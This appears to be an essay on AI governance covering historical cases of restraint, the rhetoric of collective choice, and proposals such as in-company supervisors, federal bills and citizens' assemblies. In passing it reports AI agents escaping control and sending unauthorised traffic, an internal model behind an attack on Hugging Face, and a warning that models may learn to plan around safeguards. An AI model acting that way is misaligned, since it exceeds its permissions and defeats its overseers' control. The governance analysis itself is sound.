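A similar breach in AI could do far more damage. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment affected three children, and anyone wanting to repeat it would have needed a laboratory and willing parents. If a developer published the weights of a dangerous model, thousands of people could be using copies the next day.

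### The American supersonic airliner

In the 1960s the US government paid most of the cost of developing Boeing's 2707, a passenger plane designed to fly at more than twice the speed of sound. Opponents objected to the expense, the sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding. Nobody had to check compliance, because Boeing couldn't afford to continue alone. In 1973 the government also banned civilian supersonic flights over land. Trump ordered regulators to lift that ban in 2025.

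This is the clearest example of elected politicians stopping a major technology by a recorded vote before it reached customers. But it doesn't show that a country can ignore strong competition. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but airlines flew only 14 of them. If Concorde had been very profitable, Congress might well have reversed its decision. AI developers don't need Congress's money, and their foreign rivals could continue even if the US stopped, as Britain and France did.

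### Conditions that recur

| Case | Few producers? | Visible activity? | Substitute? | Modest cost of restraint? | Shared shock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No, but few funders | Partly | Safer bacteria | Yes | No |
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No | No | No | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Partly | Allies' protection | For most members | Cuban missile crisis |
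| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, in the air | Other gases | Yes | Ozone hole |
| Heritable genome editing | No | Barely | Embryo screening | Yes | Births in 2018 |
| US supersonic airliner | One in the US | Yes | Ordinary jets | Yes, it saved money | No |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Yes, for now | Data centres, but not their use | Weaker or specialised models | For weeks, not years | Escapes by AI agents |

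Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The Baruch Plan followed the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and still failed, while Congress and the biologists at Asilomar acted without a disaster. A crisis may be necessary to get many governments to act together, but it isn't enough.

In these six cases, successful restraint was most closely associated with having little to lose by holding back. This condition was present in every success and absent from the one clear failure. That is discouraging for a long pause in AI development but less so for a short one. Anthropic was able to bear the losses from a six-week delay, and each developer would lose less from a delay if a rule bound all of them. Governments can also reduce the losses, as they did when they paid poorer countries to replace CFCs.

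The agents' escapes in 2026 alarmed legislators and the companies' own employees but killed nobody. They were a weaker shock than the ozone hole, which threatened people in every country.

### Technologies nobody remembers

Six famous cases are a poor sample, and most of them are famous because they succeeded. The conditions that successes have in common can also be misleading, because failures may share them. Suppose people have tried to restrain 60 technologies and succeeded with 12, ten of which had few producers. If 40 of the 48 failures also had few producers, the success rate would be 20 per cent both with few producers (ten out of 50) and with many (two out of ten), so the number of producers would make no difference.

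There is an opposite bias too, because the weapons that countries built are much better known than the plans that engineers dropped. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects such plans in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). They include a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet and an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication. Countries abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Maas has about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis.

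The hardest part is working out why people abandoned a technology. Maas warns that historians may assume it could never have worked, when its developers gave it up because of the danger or a treaty. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and blame social causes for a technical failure. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time explain this at least as well. Dafoe thinks that people often overstate how easily a technology could have taken a different path.

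The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which somebody gave up substantial value to avoid harm to others. This test would exclude much of Maas's list, such as projects that ended because they were too expensive, but it is closer to the choice that AI developers face. The project's description, last updated in October 2023, sets out a method but no overall findings, and nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how often this kind of restraint works.

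Maas found that projects were easier to abandon when they were years away from any profitable use, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He judged in 2022 that AI largely lacked all three conditions. Developers now earn billions from each generation of models while they work on the next, and several companies compete to build it. Only the third condition has clearly shifted in favour of restraint since then, as public dislike of AI has grown.

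## When is it misleading to say that humanity is choosing?

Biologists decided to pause their own experiments with recombinant DNA, and 51 senators decided to stop funding a supersonic airliner. Writers on AI are often less specific about who decides, saying that "we" must decide or that "humanity" is choosing its future. This wording is harmless when everyone knows whom they mean, but it is misleading when they credit a decision to a group that couldn't have made it, because readers may then stop looking for the people who did.

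### Four uses of "we"

A speaker can use "we" or "humanity" to describe who is acting, to say who will feel the effects, to assign responsibility, or to urge people to organise.

JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "we will make every effort to encourage pro-growth AI policies" (quoted in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*). Vance used "we" to mean the Trump administration, which had the officials and legal powers to do what he promised.

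Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Here "humanity" means everyone who will feel the effects. The sentence leaves out who is handing over the power, although Amodei runs one of the companies doing it. It also suggests that everyone will receive the power, when most of it will go to whoever controls the models.

In September 2026 Amodei said, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Only developers improve models, so this responsibility is theirs. The plan that followed divided the work more carefully among Anthropic, the industry and governments.

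In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also uses "we" to urge people to organise: "We now, globally and collectively, need to activate a slow and rickety policy apparatus." No such worldwide group exists yet, but he says what he wants from governments, including mandatory outside tests and the power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

Scientists make similar appeals. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore points out that society appears in it only as a beneficiary, and asks, "Who is 'we'?" She makes the same complaint about two widely read forecasts, saying that *AI 2027* treats the public as people for elites to protect, and that *Europe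 2031* treats them at best as an audience to rally behind a plan made in Brussels and in boardrooms.

The statement's signatories at least said who should act, and they may have been right about who has the power to act. Landemore objects that they didn't ask whether anyone else should have some of that power, so she wants a worldwide public consultation.

### Maas and Chesterman

Matthijs Maas, who collected the examples of abandoned technologies described earlier, has made the fullest recent case that the future of AI is still open to choice. LawAI's summary of his 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, calls AI's path "not preordained" and its governance "a human choice". Maas wants readers to reject what he calls "epistemic and political pessimism", the belief that nobody can make useful decisions now because AI's future is either too uncertain or inevitable.

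Maas draws much of his support for this from history. The United States revised its definition of a "supercomputer" six times between 1991 and 2001, raising the threshold from 195 million to 85 billion operations a second. Rules can therefore survive fast technical change if somebody keeps updating them. *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* adds that international rules don't need to be a single worldwide treaty, and that ideas once outside the political mainstream have often become acceptable. Maas also suggests that people have a responsibility to choose, joking that the book is not for those who "find it more comforting to pretend" otherwise.

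Chesterman reviewed the book and found that it uses the word "we" more than 400 times. He argues that showing why "we" need global rules doesn't explain why the people with power would create them. Governments and companies hold different kinds of power, and both may have little reason to use it for a common purpose.

Chesterman's best example is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. The governments committed to making their own laws on digital technology consistent with human rights, but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights. For most earlier agreements, even "we, the governments" would have exaggerated how many governments took part. According to a UN count that Chesterman cites, only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and a hundred had joined none.

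The count of 400 is weak evidence on its own, since academics often use "we" to mean themselves and their readers. But a second reviewer noticed the same gap. In *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Rayón-Viña (2026) finds that Maas says little about who would gain and lose from each reform, or why companies that benefit from secrecy would accept limits.

Maas and Chesterman can both be right. The supercomputer rule shows that a government with an office in charge of a threshold can keep changing it. No office is in charge of the pace of AI worldwide, so a slower pace can be possible even if no one is able to choose it.

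### What makes a group an agent?

Some groups really can choose. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the conditions in *Group Agency* (2011). A group agent is organised so that, as a single body, it has a view of how things are, has goals, and can act on those goals in the light of that view. A company that judges its product unsafe, wants to avoid lawsuits and withdraws the product meets these conditions, even if several of its directors disagreed.

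A group agent also has to keep its judgements reasonably consistent over time and have somebody with the authority to speak for it, or nobody could rely on its promises. Nobody can sign anything on behalf of humanity, whereas Anthropic's managers can sign a contract that binds their successors until 2036.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts with two people out for a walk together. On her account, they have a joint commitment because each has openly shown that they are ready to walk with the other. Neither can cancel it alone, and if one turns down a side street without a word, the other is entitled to object. But two strangers who happen to be walking side by side owe each other no explanation.

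Gilbert's account helps explain why so little followed when Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay in September. Each publicly favoured a slower pace, but they did not jointly commit to one, so no other company could complain of a broken agreement when Meta or OpenAI released its next model. The White House accord later that month was closer to a joint commitment, but it set no limit on speed.

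Humanity doesn't qualify on either account. Its eight billion members have no common procedure for forming a judgement, and they have never told each other that they are ready to act together.

### Three voters and a limit on AI

A procedure matters because a group's opinion is not simply the sum of its members' opinions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must decide whether to limit AI development. They agree that they should adopt a limit if AI is dangerous and the limit can be enforced, and not otherwise.

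| | Is AI dangerous? | Can a limit be enforced? | Adopt a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for a limit and still rejects the limit. Pettit called this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma.

He developed the idea from a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. In an example from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, a prisoner should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. Two of the three judges therefore vote for a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

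The three voters can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two reasons and letting the results decide whether there is a limit, but then they adopt a limit that two of them oppose. Or they can vote only on the limit and reject it, but then they can't explain the result by pointing to what most of them believe about the reasons. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit asks which method a democracy should use. Whoever chooses the method for Ana, Ben and Chloe also decides whether there will be a limit. Until somebody does, there is no answer to what the three of them have chosen.

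List and Pettit take such cases as evidence that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members, and that groups are therefore agents in their own right. Critics reply that the members' aims and the voting rules still explain everything. For example, Ben could defeat the limit under the first method by pretending to think that AI is safe. His tactical vote would then explain the group's decision without any appeal to a group mind.

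The problem becomes more likely as groups grow. If every answer were an independent coin toss, three voters would end up in this position about 9 per cent of the time, and a very large group almost 25 per cent of the time. Suppose 60 per cent of a country thinks AI is dangerous, and 60 per cent thinks a limit could be enforced. The share that believes both could be anything from 20 to 60 per cent, and would be 36 per cent if the two opinions were unrelated. So a politician can't infer from these two majorities that the public wants a limit. Polling people directly about a pause gives better evidence, though nobody has to act on the result.

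### Can strangers be responsible for failing to organise?

A group that can't make decisions might still be to blame for not becoming one that can. The philosopher Virginia Held argued for this in a 1970 paper, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*

Suppose several strangers on a train watch one passenger attack another. None of them could safely stop the attacker alone, but together they could do it easily. Held argued that if any reasonable person could see what they ought to do, the strangers are responsible as a collection for not doing it. Sometimes it is obvious that people must act but not how. If the strangers found a man trapped under a collapsed building and disagreed about how to free him, they might be to blame for failing to organise themselves well enough to choose a method, but they wouldn't be to blame for failing to use a particular one.

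It seems that many people agree something should happen with AI but disagree about what, and that they have no way of deciding.

One objection is that strangers can't act as a group until they have organised, so they can't fail to act as a group either. On this view, each passenger is to blame only for their own silence. A practical advantage of this view is that each person can learn from it what to do next time, such as shouting out a plan. Held's defenders can reply that each passenger could truthfully say "my shout alone would have changed nothing", and that a view is mistaken if it lets this excuse all of them.

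Schmid's *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* defends a version of Held's conclusion. He argues that a random collection can be blamed if its members have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together, and that this knowledge matters more than organisation. Train passengers who see an attack can easily have this knowledge, but eight billion people don't have it about AI, because they disagree about how fast development should go and most of them can't consult each other.

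Saying that humanity is choosing also raises the problem of how to divide the blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains that philosophers disagree about whether a group's responsibility can be divided among its members at all. Dividing it equally would be absurd here, because a farmer in Kenya would bear as much responsibility for the pace of AI as the chief executive who orders a training run.

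Held's argument is therefore unconvincing when applied to humanity but quite strong when applied to the heads of the leading AI companies. They know each other, several of them have said that the pace is dangerous, and they disagree mainly about the method, so their situation is close to the case of the trapped man. Competition law partly excuses them for not signing a pact, but not for failing to design a procedure that governments could approve. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is at best a start toward one.

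### Humanity as one person

In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on risks that could destroy humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord deliberately treats humanity as an agent. He compares it to an adolescent whose strength is growing faster than its judgement, and asks which virtues it lacks, such as patience and prudence. He argues that its strategy should be to make itself safe from extinction first, and then to reflect at length on what kind of future it wants.

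Ord's approach is useful for working out what would be best for everyone, including people not yet born. A country or company that considers only its own interests will ignore most of the harm from a global disaster. But Ord doesn't think humanity already behaves as one agent. He expects separate countries to do too little about these risks, much as Olson would.

The comparison with an adolescent is more misleading. A teenager who drives too fast risks his own life, but with AI, the people who choose the speed are largely not the ones who bear most of the danger. Calling this humanity's youthful recklessness spreads the blame across eight billion people and understates the responsibility of the few who decide.

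Amodei uses the same image in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" that is "both turbulent and inevitable" and will test humanity as a species. Quartz observes that the essay also reads as a positioning statement. Ord was an academic describing a danger from outside the industry, but Amodei heads a frontier developer that is helping to create the test he describes.

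### A test for claims about collective choice

Anyone who reads that a group has chosen something, or is about to, can ask four questions:

- Did the group have a procedure for reaching a decision?
- Could that procedure have produced a different decision?
- Would anyone have carried the different decision out?
- Did the people who will live with the result have a say?

The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows why a group needs a procedure. A procedure that can produce only one result doesn't give anyone a choice, and a decision that nobody carries out has no effect, as OpenAI's directors discovered when they dismissed Altman. A group can make a real choice without consulting the people it will affect, as companies do every day, but it can't claim to have chosen on their behalf.

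The table applies these questions to three of the statements quoted above. Amodei's call for a slower pace has two rows because its "we" could mean his own company or all frontier developers.

| Statement | Group | Procedure? | Could decide otherwise? | Carried out? | A say for those who live with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" | Everyone | No | No | No | No |
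| "We must slow the pace" | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "We must slow the pace" | All frontier developers | No | No | No | No |
| "We will make every effort to encourage pro-growth AI policies" | Trump administration | Yes | Yes | Mostly | American voters, indirectly |

Amodei doesn't claim that humanity is choosing to receive its new power, so his sentence isn't false. It would be misleading to use it to argue that humanity had accepted the risks. It would be more accurate to say that a few companies are building something that will affect everyone.

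Anthropic can act on his call for a slower pace because its managers can order a delay, as they did in November. But people across the industry had no way to accept the proposal together.

Vance's promise is the least misleading. The administration had the power to make policy, and it showed that it could also decide otherwise when it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. Americans had elected it, though probably few of them voted mainly on AI. People elsewhere had no vote, so Vance could speak for the US government but not for the world.

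No election includes everybody, and children and future generations never vote. If a choice required perfect representation, nobody could say that Ireland had chosen anything. It is more useful to compare the group said to be choosing with the people who had a say, and to worry when the group is far larger.

A call to organise doesn't have to pass the test, because its purpose is to create a group. It is fairer to ask whether the speaker says who should do what first. For example, "Congress should let a regulator block unsafe models" assigns a task to the 535 members of Congress, while "We need to act on AI" doesn't assign a task to anyone.

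### "Nobody can stop it"

The opposite mistake is to say that AI is coming whatever anyone does. People who say this often assume that because nobody can stop every training run in the world, nobody can stop any particular one, when in fact each run has somebody who can stop it.

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible", then adds that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". The two statements are compatible if the first is about the whole world and the second is about his company. A reader who misses the change of subject may conclude that Anthropic has no choice about what it builds.

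Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because new technologies develop where there is money and laws can change where the money is. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere but notes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock market listing because of it. He also thinks that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the industry shouldn't design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. The listing is a good example of an identifiable decision, since no rival forced Anthropic to sell shares in November, although it still needed to raise money somehow.

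Companies aren't the only ones who talk of inevitability. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three texts: a warning that AI could cause human extinction, a manifesto for building faster, and the research philosophy of an institute concerned with AI's present harms. They conclude that all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt the writers' own remedy, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider.

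Their evidence is thin, because they chose only one text for each camp. "This will end badly unless you act" is also a warning, not a claim that nobody can act. But they cite a broader study of official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable. The study suggests that such talk can reinforce itself, because governments that have made promises and investments then need AI to deliver.

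Weaker countries may lose the most from this. theglobal.blog's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) argues that Europe still has something to bargain with, such as ASML's chipmaking machines and a large market. A poorer state that accepts the story of inevitability may see only a choice between depending on one foreign power or another, and overlook alternatives such as buying jointly with its neighbours.

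A false belief about what is possible can settle a matter for a long time without anyone deciding it. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas mentions that for centuries nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because people widely and wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

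## What institutions could make a collective choice real?

Anyone who wanted a mechanised sawmill only had to learn that Parliament hadn't banned them. Slowing AI down takes more than correcting a false belief, because no existing body can set a pace for every developer and make them all keep to it. A body that could do this would have to:

- cover every developer able to train a frontier model, including those that publish weights or use their models only internally;
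- find out about dangers while there is still time to act;
- have the power to stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release;
- make breaking its rules cost more than following them;
- represent the people who will live with the results.

Timely information is hard to get. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside body reading the same logs might not have understood it any sooner.

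Representation could come from an elected legislature, a citizens' assembly or an agreement between governments. Austin also wants any such arrangement to be transparent and accountable, which would rule out a framework the public can't read.

An institution can be useful without meeting all five requirements. The UN's climate panel cannot force governments to cut emissions, but they rely on its reports when they negotiate.

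### Supervisors inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would provide timely information about two companies. Anthropic cited bank supervision as a model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that its plan leaves out three things that make bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement. The supervisor escalates in steps that everyone knows in advance, from a question to a warning to an order. As a final step, the supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

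They propose an equivalent for AI. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay a team inside each company. A team with a concern would take it to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt a training run above a stated amount of compute, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment.

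If the manager had two days to respond, the board five and the independent body seven, a dispute could last two weeks, and a company could release its model in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, with a right to a fast appeal for the company.

Developers could set this up by contract, without waiting for a law. The power to stop would take effect only once an agreed number of developers had joined, to protect the first company to sign. In the assurance game between Alder and Birch, this clause would let Alder sign without the risk of pacing alone. The clearing house that New York's banks ran before the United States had a central bank is a precedent. It examined its members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed.

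The comparison with banks also shows how supervision fails. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concern for years. It never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. AI supervisors would have further problems. A bank supervisor can check whether a bank has enough capital, but there is no agreed number for judging whether a model is safe. A bank also needs a licence to operate, while an AI developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. And once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no single company for a supervisor to work inside.

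Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and expect that supervision will need a law to last. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted their ideas. Their argument about pay and power is still persuasive, because an evaluator who depends on the company's money and can only write a report can at most influence the company's decisions.

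### Three plans for a federal law

OpenAI, Amodei and the advocacy group ARI each published a plan for federal legislation in the summer of 2026.

| Requirement | OpenAI | Amodei, in June | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The most capable models | Models above a compute threshold | Large developers, including their internal models |
| Timely information | Government evaluation before release; periodic outside assessments | Compulsory outside tests; prompt incident reports | Permanent government examiners; quarterly reports on automated research |
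| Power to stop | None | Government can block or reverse a release | Government can halt training, internal use or release in an emergency |
| Enforcement | Penalties for breaking the duties; liability for severe harm | Mainly the power over releases | Penalties, and court-approved extensions of emergency orders |
| Representation | American voters, through Congress | The same | The same, though states may set stricter rules |

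OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

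Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary with the same title. She accepts that there is a respectable reason not to let a single government censor stand between a company and its customers. But she points out that an evaluator that can't withhold permission can only advise. Publishing a warning may embarrass a developer, and courts may later make it pay for the damage, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

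The deadline makes this worse because permission is automatic once it passes. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and CAISI has the staff to evaluate 12 on time. The other eight could go on sale before their evaluations are finished, most likely in the busiest months. Khan suggests either giving CAISI enough money to keep up or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension of the deadline.

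OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress does this before CAISI has working tests, California's SB 53 will stop applying before its replacement works in practice. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and CAISI would develop its measurements with the companies it evaluates. Khan considers this collaboration the companies' most lasting source of influence under the plan, because by shaping the benchmarks they would help decide what counts as dangerous.

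Amodei published his plan eight days after OpenAI's. He would have outside testers examine models for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on these grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism. This would amount to statutory licensing for the largest models, since a developer could not keep selling a model that failed.

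The testers could be government employees or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei's example is the Federal Aviation Administration, whose history shows the danger of relying on private testers. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, the agency had let Boeing check its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The power to block in the June plan also applies to deployment, so it might not have covered the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Amodei later called for compulsory waiting periods, which would close some of that gap.

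ARI explicitly covers internal models. Its rules would apply to any developer that has started training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would monitor each company continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Developers would report every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated and what share of the results humans had checked. They would have four business days to report any major change.

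In an emergency, named senior officials could order a company to halt development, internal use or a release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If this rule had applied to the export controls on Fable, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by 15 June. Instead the controls lasted 18 days, and no judge examined the evidence.

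That standard of proof protects companies from arbitrary orders but may be too strict for training runs, because a half-trained model may show little sign of what it will be able to do. To address this, ARI proposes that emergency orders be rare and that each developer write the conditions for stopping into its own safety framework, which would have to meet a federal minimum. Examiners could then enforce the company's own rule without proving that a disaster was close.

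ARI's plan comes closest to meeting the first four requirements within the United States, but it would still depend on a regulator being able to hire people whom AI companies pay far more. None of the three plans could stop a training run in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, and none would give people outside the United States a vote.

### Permission to cooperate

Congress could also exempt safety agreements from competition law. In its plan, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. This would help them find dangers sooner, but the proposal does not cover agreements to slow down, which are the safety agreements that look most like a cartel.

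The US Defense Production Act offers a possible model. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, who then have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether the Act could cover an agreement between companies to delay training AI models.

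An antitrust exemption would make it easier for developers to cooperate, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a developer, and companies that preferred to race could stay out. It could also hurt customers, because developers allowed to discuss when to release their models might be tempted to discuss prices too. A sensible exemption would therefore cover only published limits on dangerous capabilities, require a government official at every meeting, and expire unless Congress renewed it. It would be most useful alongside a law like ARI's, because the regulator could then enforce what the companies had agreed.

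### What could a citizens' assembly decide?

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen largely by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Landemore proposes a three-tier worldwide consultation on AI that would end with such assemblies. First, companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, which could produce draft principles within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, countries would hold their own assemblies, and where possible referendums, and a global assembly would approve or amend the result.

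She acknowledges that the quick version has weaknesses. Chatbot users aren't a fair sample of humanity, and the models that summarise their answers have leanings too. She cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 models with surveys from 88 countries, in which some models were more secular or more individualist than any country surveyed. Breaking the results down by region and having several models check each other would help somewhat, but the companies being governed would still own all the models.

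The resulting principles would not be legally binding. Landemore compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She hopes that countries or companies that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. The governments and companies that control the research and chips would have to impose this penalty, and some of them are among the most likely to refuse to take part.

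In a second essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describe two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. They note that American companies use the second to excuse the first. They treat both races as stag hunts, also called assurance games, and conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. That assurance would come partly from verification and partly from a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators engaged by the companies, who judge models by the companies' own thresholds, can't be that witness for a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of companies and governments.

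An assembly would probably be better at representing people than at reassuring governments. If organisers drew 150 people at random from the whole world, about six would be American and 26 Chinese. That is fair by population, but the US and Chinese governments would have to trust 118 people from countries with far less to lose in the AI race. Even an assembly they trusted to confirm that the other side was holding back would not be enough if either government is in a prisoner's dilemma, because that government would still gain by racing ahead.

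Irish governments have acted on some recommendations from citizens' assemblies but dropped or changed others. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered abortion, and 64 per cent of the members who voted favoured allowing it without restriction as to reason. The government called a referendum the next year, and 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. An earlier convention, which included politicians, had led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage by referendum in 2015, but the government dropped its proposal for a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16. In 2024, voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments based on another assembly's proposals, which the government had reworded.

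The 150 members of the French Citizens' Convention on Climate produced 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to submit them "without filter" to parliament, to voters in a referendum, or to his ministers. He rejected three almost immediately, and the government and parliament weakened many others. In early 2021, the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

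In both countries, an assembly had its largest effect when politicians who already had the power to act chose to do so. Ireland's constitution also gave them a natural next step, because any amendment needs a referendum. A global assembly on AI would have no government to receive its recommendations and no electorate to vote on them.

A citizens' assembly could still do some jobs well. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, recommends using assemblies to say how much risk a society should accept, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether officials kept to them. An assembly is too slow to diagnose an escaped agent, and its members may not be able to see the evidence safely. This division of work would fit ARI's plan, in which officials act within hours but somebody has to decide what counts as severe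 harm.

Some political scientists doubt that assemblies deserve so much attention. Henry Farrell, in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, connects them to what the theorist Hanna Pitkin called descriptive representation, the idea that people who resemble the public can stand in for it. But assembly members don't have to answer to the public, since nobody can vote them out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* proposes studying lasting publics instead, and how they shape what people do together. Trade unions and political parties, for instance, still exist when a minister breaks a promise, whereas an assembly has usually disbanded by then.

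Including large numbers of people is less of a problem than it used to be. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools for summarising discussion could let tens of thousands of people take part while still talking in small groups. Patel and Wilson (*Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, 2025) reported that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, which would discuss climate change at first.

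### What international bodies can do

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI between governments. The panel's first brief, published in September 2026, dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned that stopping this attack gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems, and that models may learn to understand today's safeguards and plan around them. The panel can influence governments with such warnings, but it can't demand a company's records or order anyone to stop.

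Britain wants governments to agree on more. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
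- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is due to propose international standards. It has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This makes the first aim hard to meet, even if governments sign an agreement.

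The G20 is promising in one respect, because the countries where the leading developers are based, including the United States and China, all belong to it. But its declarations rest on consensus and have no legal force. Nothing published so far gives the compact a limit on training, a power to stop a model or a penalty. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both Washington and Beijing on board.

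The US government will be hard to persuade. Deccan Herald reported in 2025 that the Trump administration had rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" over AI. In September 2026, under the American presidency, the G20 produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Information Centre, 2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. The administration might accept incident reporting more readily than inspections, since it has already discussed an AI hotline with China.

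Britain could pass its own AI law while it negotiates with other countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could cover at least part of a frontier developer. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation. If the talks fail, Britain may have neither an agreement nor a dedicated law.

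Other proposals copy the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, with inspectors checking that no country trained a model above an agreed limit. This would give governments much better information than the UN panel can. But the atomic agency can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. An AI agency with the same procedure would have little power over the two countries it most needed to restrain, unless each expected the other to resume racing as soon as cheating was discovered.

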